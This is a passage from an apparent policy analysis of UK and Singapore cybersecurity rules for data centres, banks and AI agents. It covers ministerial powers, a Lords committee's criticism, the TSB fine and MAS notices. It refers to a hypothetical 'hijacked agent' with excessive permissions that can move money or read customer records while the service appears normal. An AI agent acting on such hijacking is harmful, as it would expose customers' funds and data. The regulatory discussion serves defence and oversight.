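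Binding rules may later follow voluntary guidance. Britain's bill would let ministers add sectors and security requirements through secondary legislation, and they could use that power to turn parts of the Code into law. The power would start on the day the bill became law, before the data-centre duties. Some members of the Lords think the government is moving too slowly. In November the chamber's National Resilience Committee said that the bill fell short and urged ministers to widen the scope of cybersecurity regulation, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

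### How much financial supervision adds

For banks, financial supervision removes much of the difference in binding force. In both countries, a bank is responsible for the cluster and the agent under the same general duties, and supervisors have used their powers. In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million over a failed move to a new computer platform, partly because the bank had managed its outsourcing badly. But that case and the DBS case concerned outages that customers noticed at once, whereas a hijacked agent may leave the service running normally.

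MAS's notices contain specific duties on administrator accounts and downtime, which suit Incident A. For Incident B, a supervisor can enforce only a general duty, because the detailed advice is not binding. The supervisor could narrow this gap by asking banks to explain any departure from the Code or the CSA guidelines when they use agents that can move money or read customer records. Banks could still use another method if they showed that it worked.

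Supervisors have less influence over the supplier of the agent's model. They can require the bank to negotiate better terms or choose another supplier, and if Britain designated an AI developer, they could question that developer directly. Outside finance, there is not even this indirect pressure. A hotel chain could connect the same model to its guests' records and refund system with the same excessive permissions. Data protection law would cover the records, but no financial supervisor would ask about the refunds. The data centre's operator could soon have stricter cybersecurity duties than the hotel chain.
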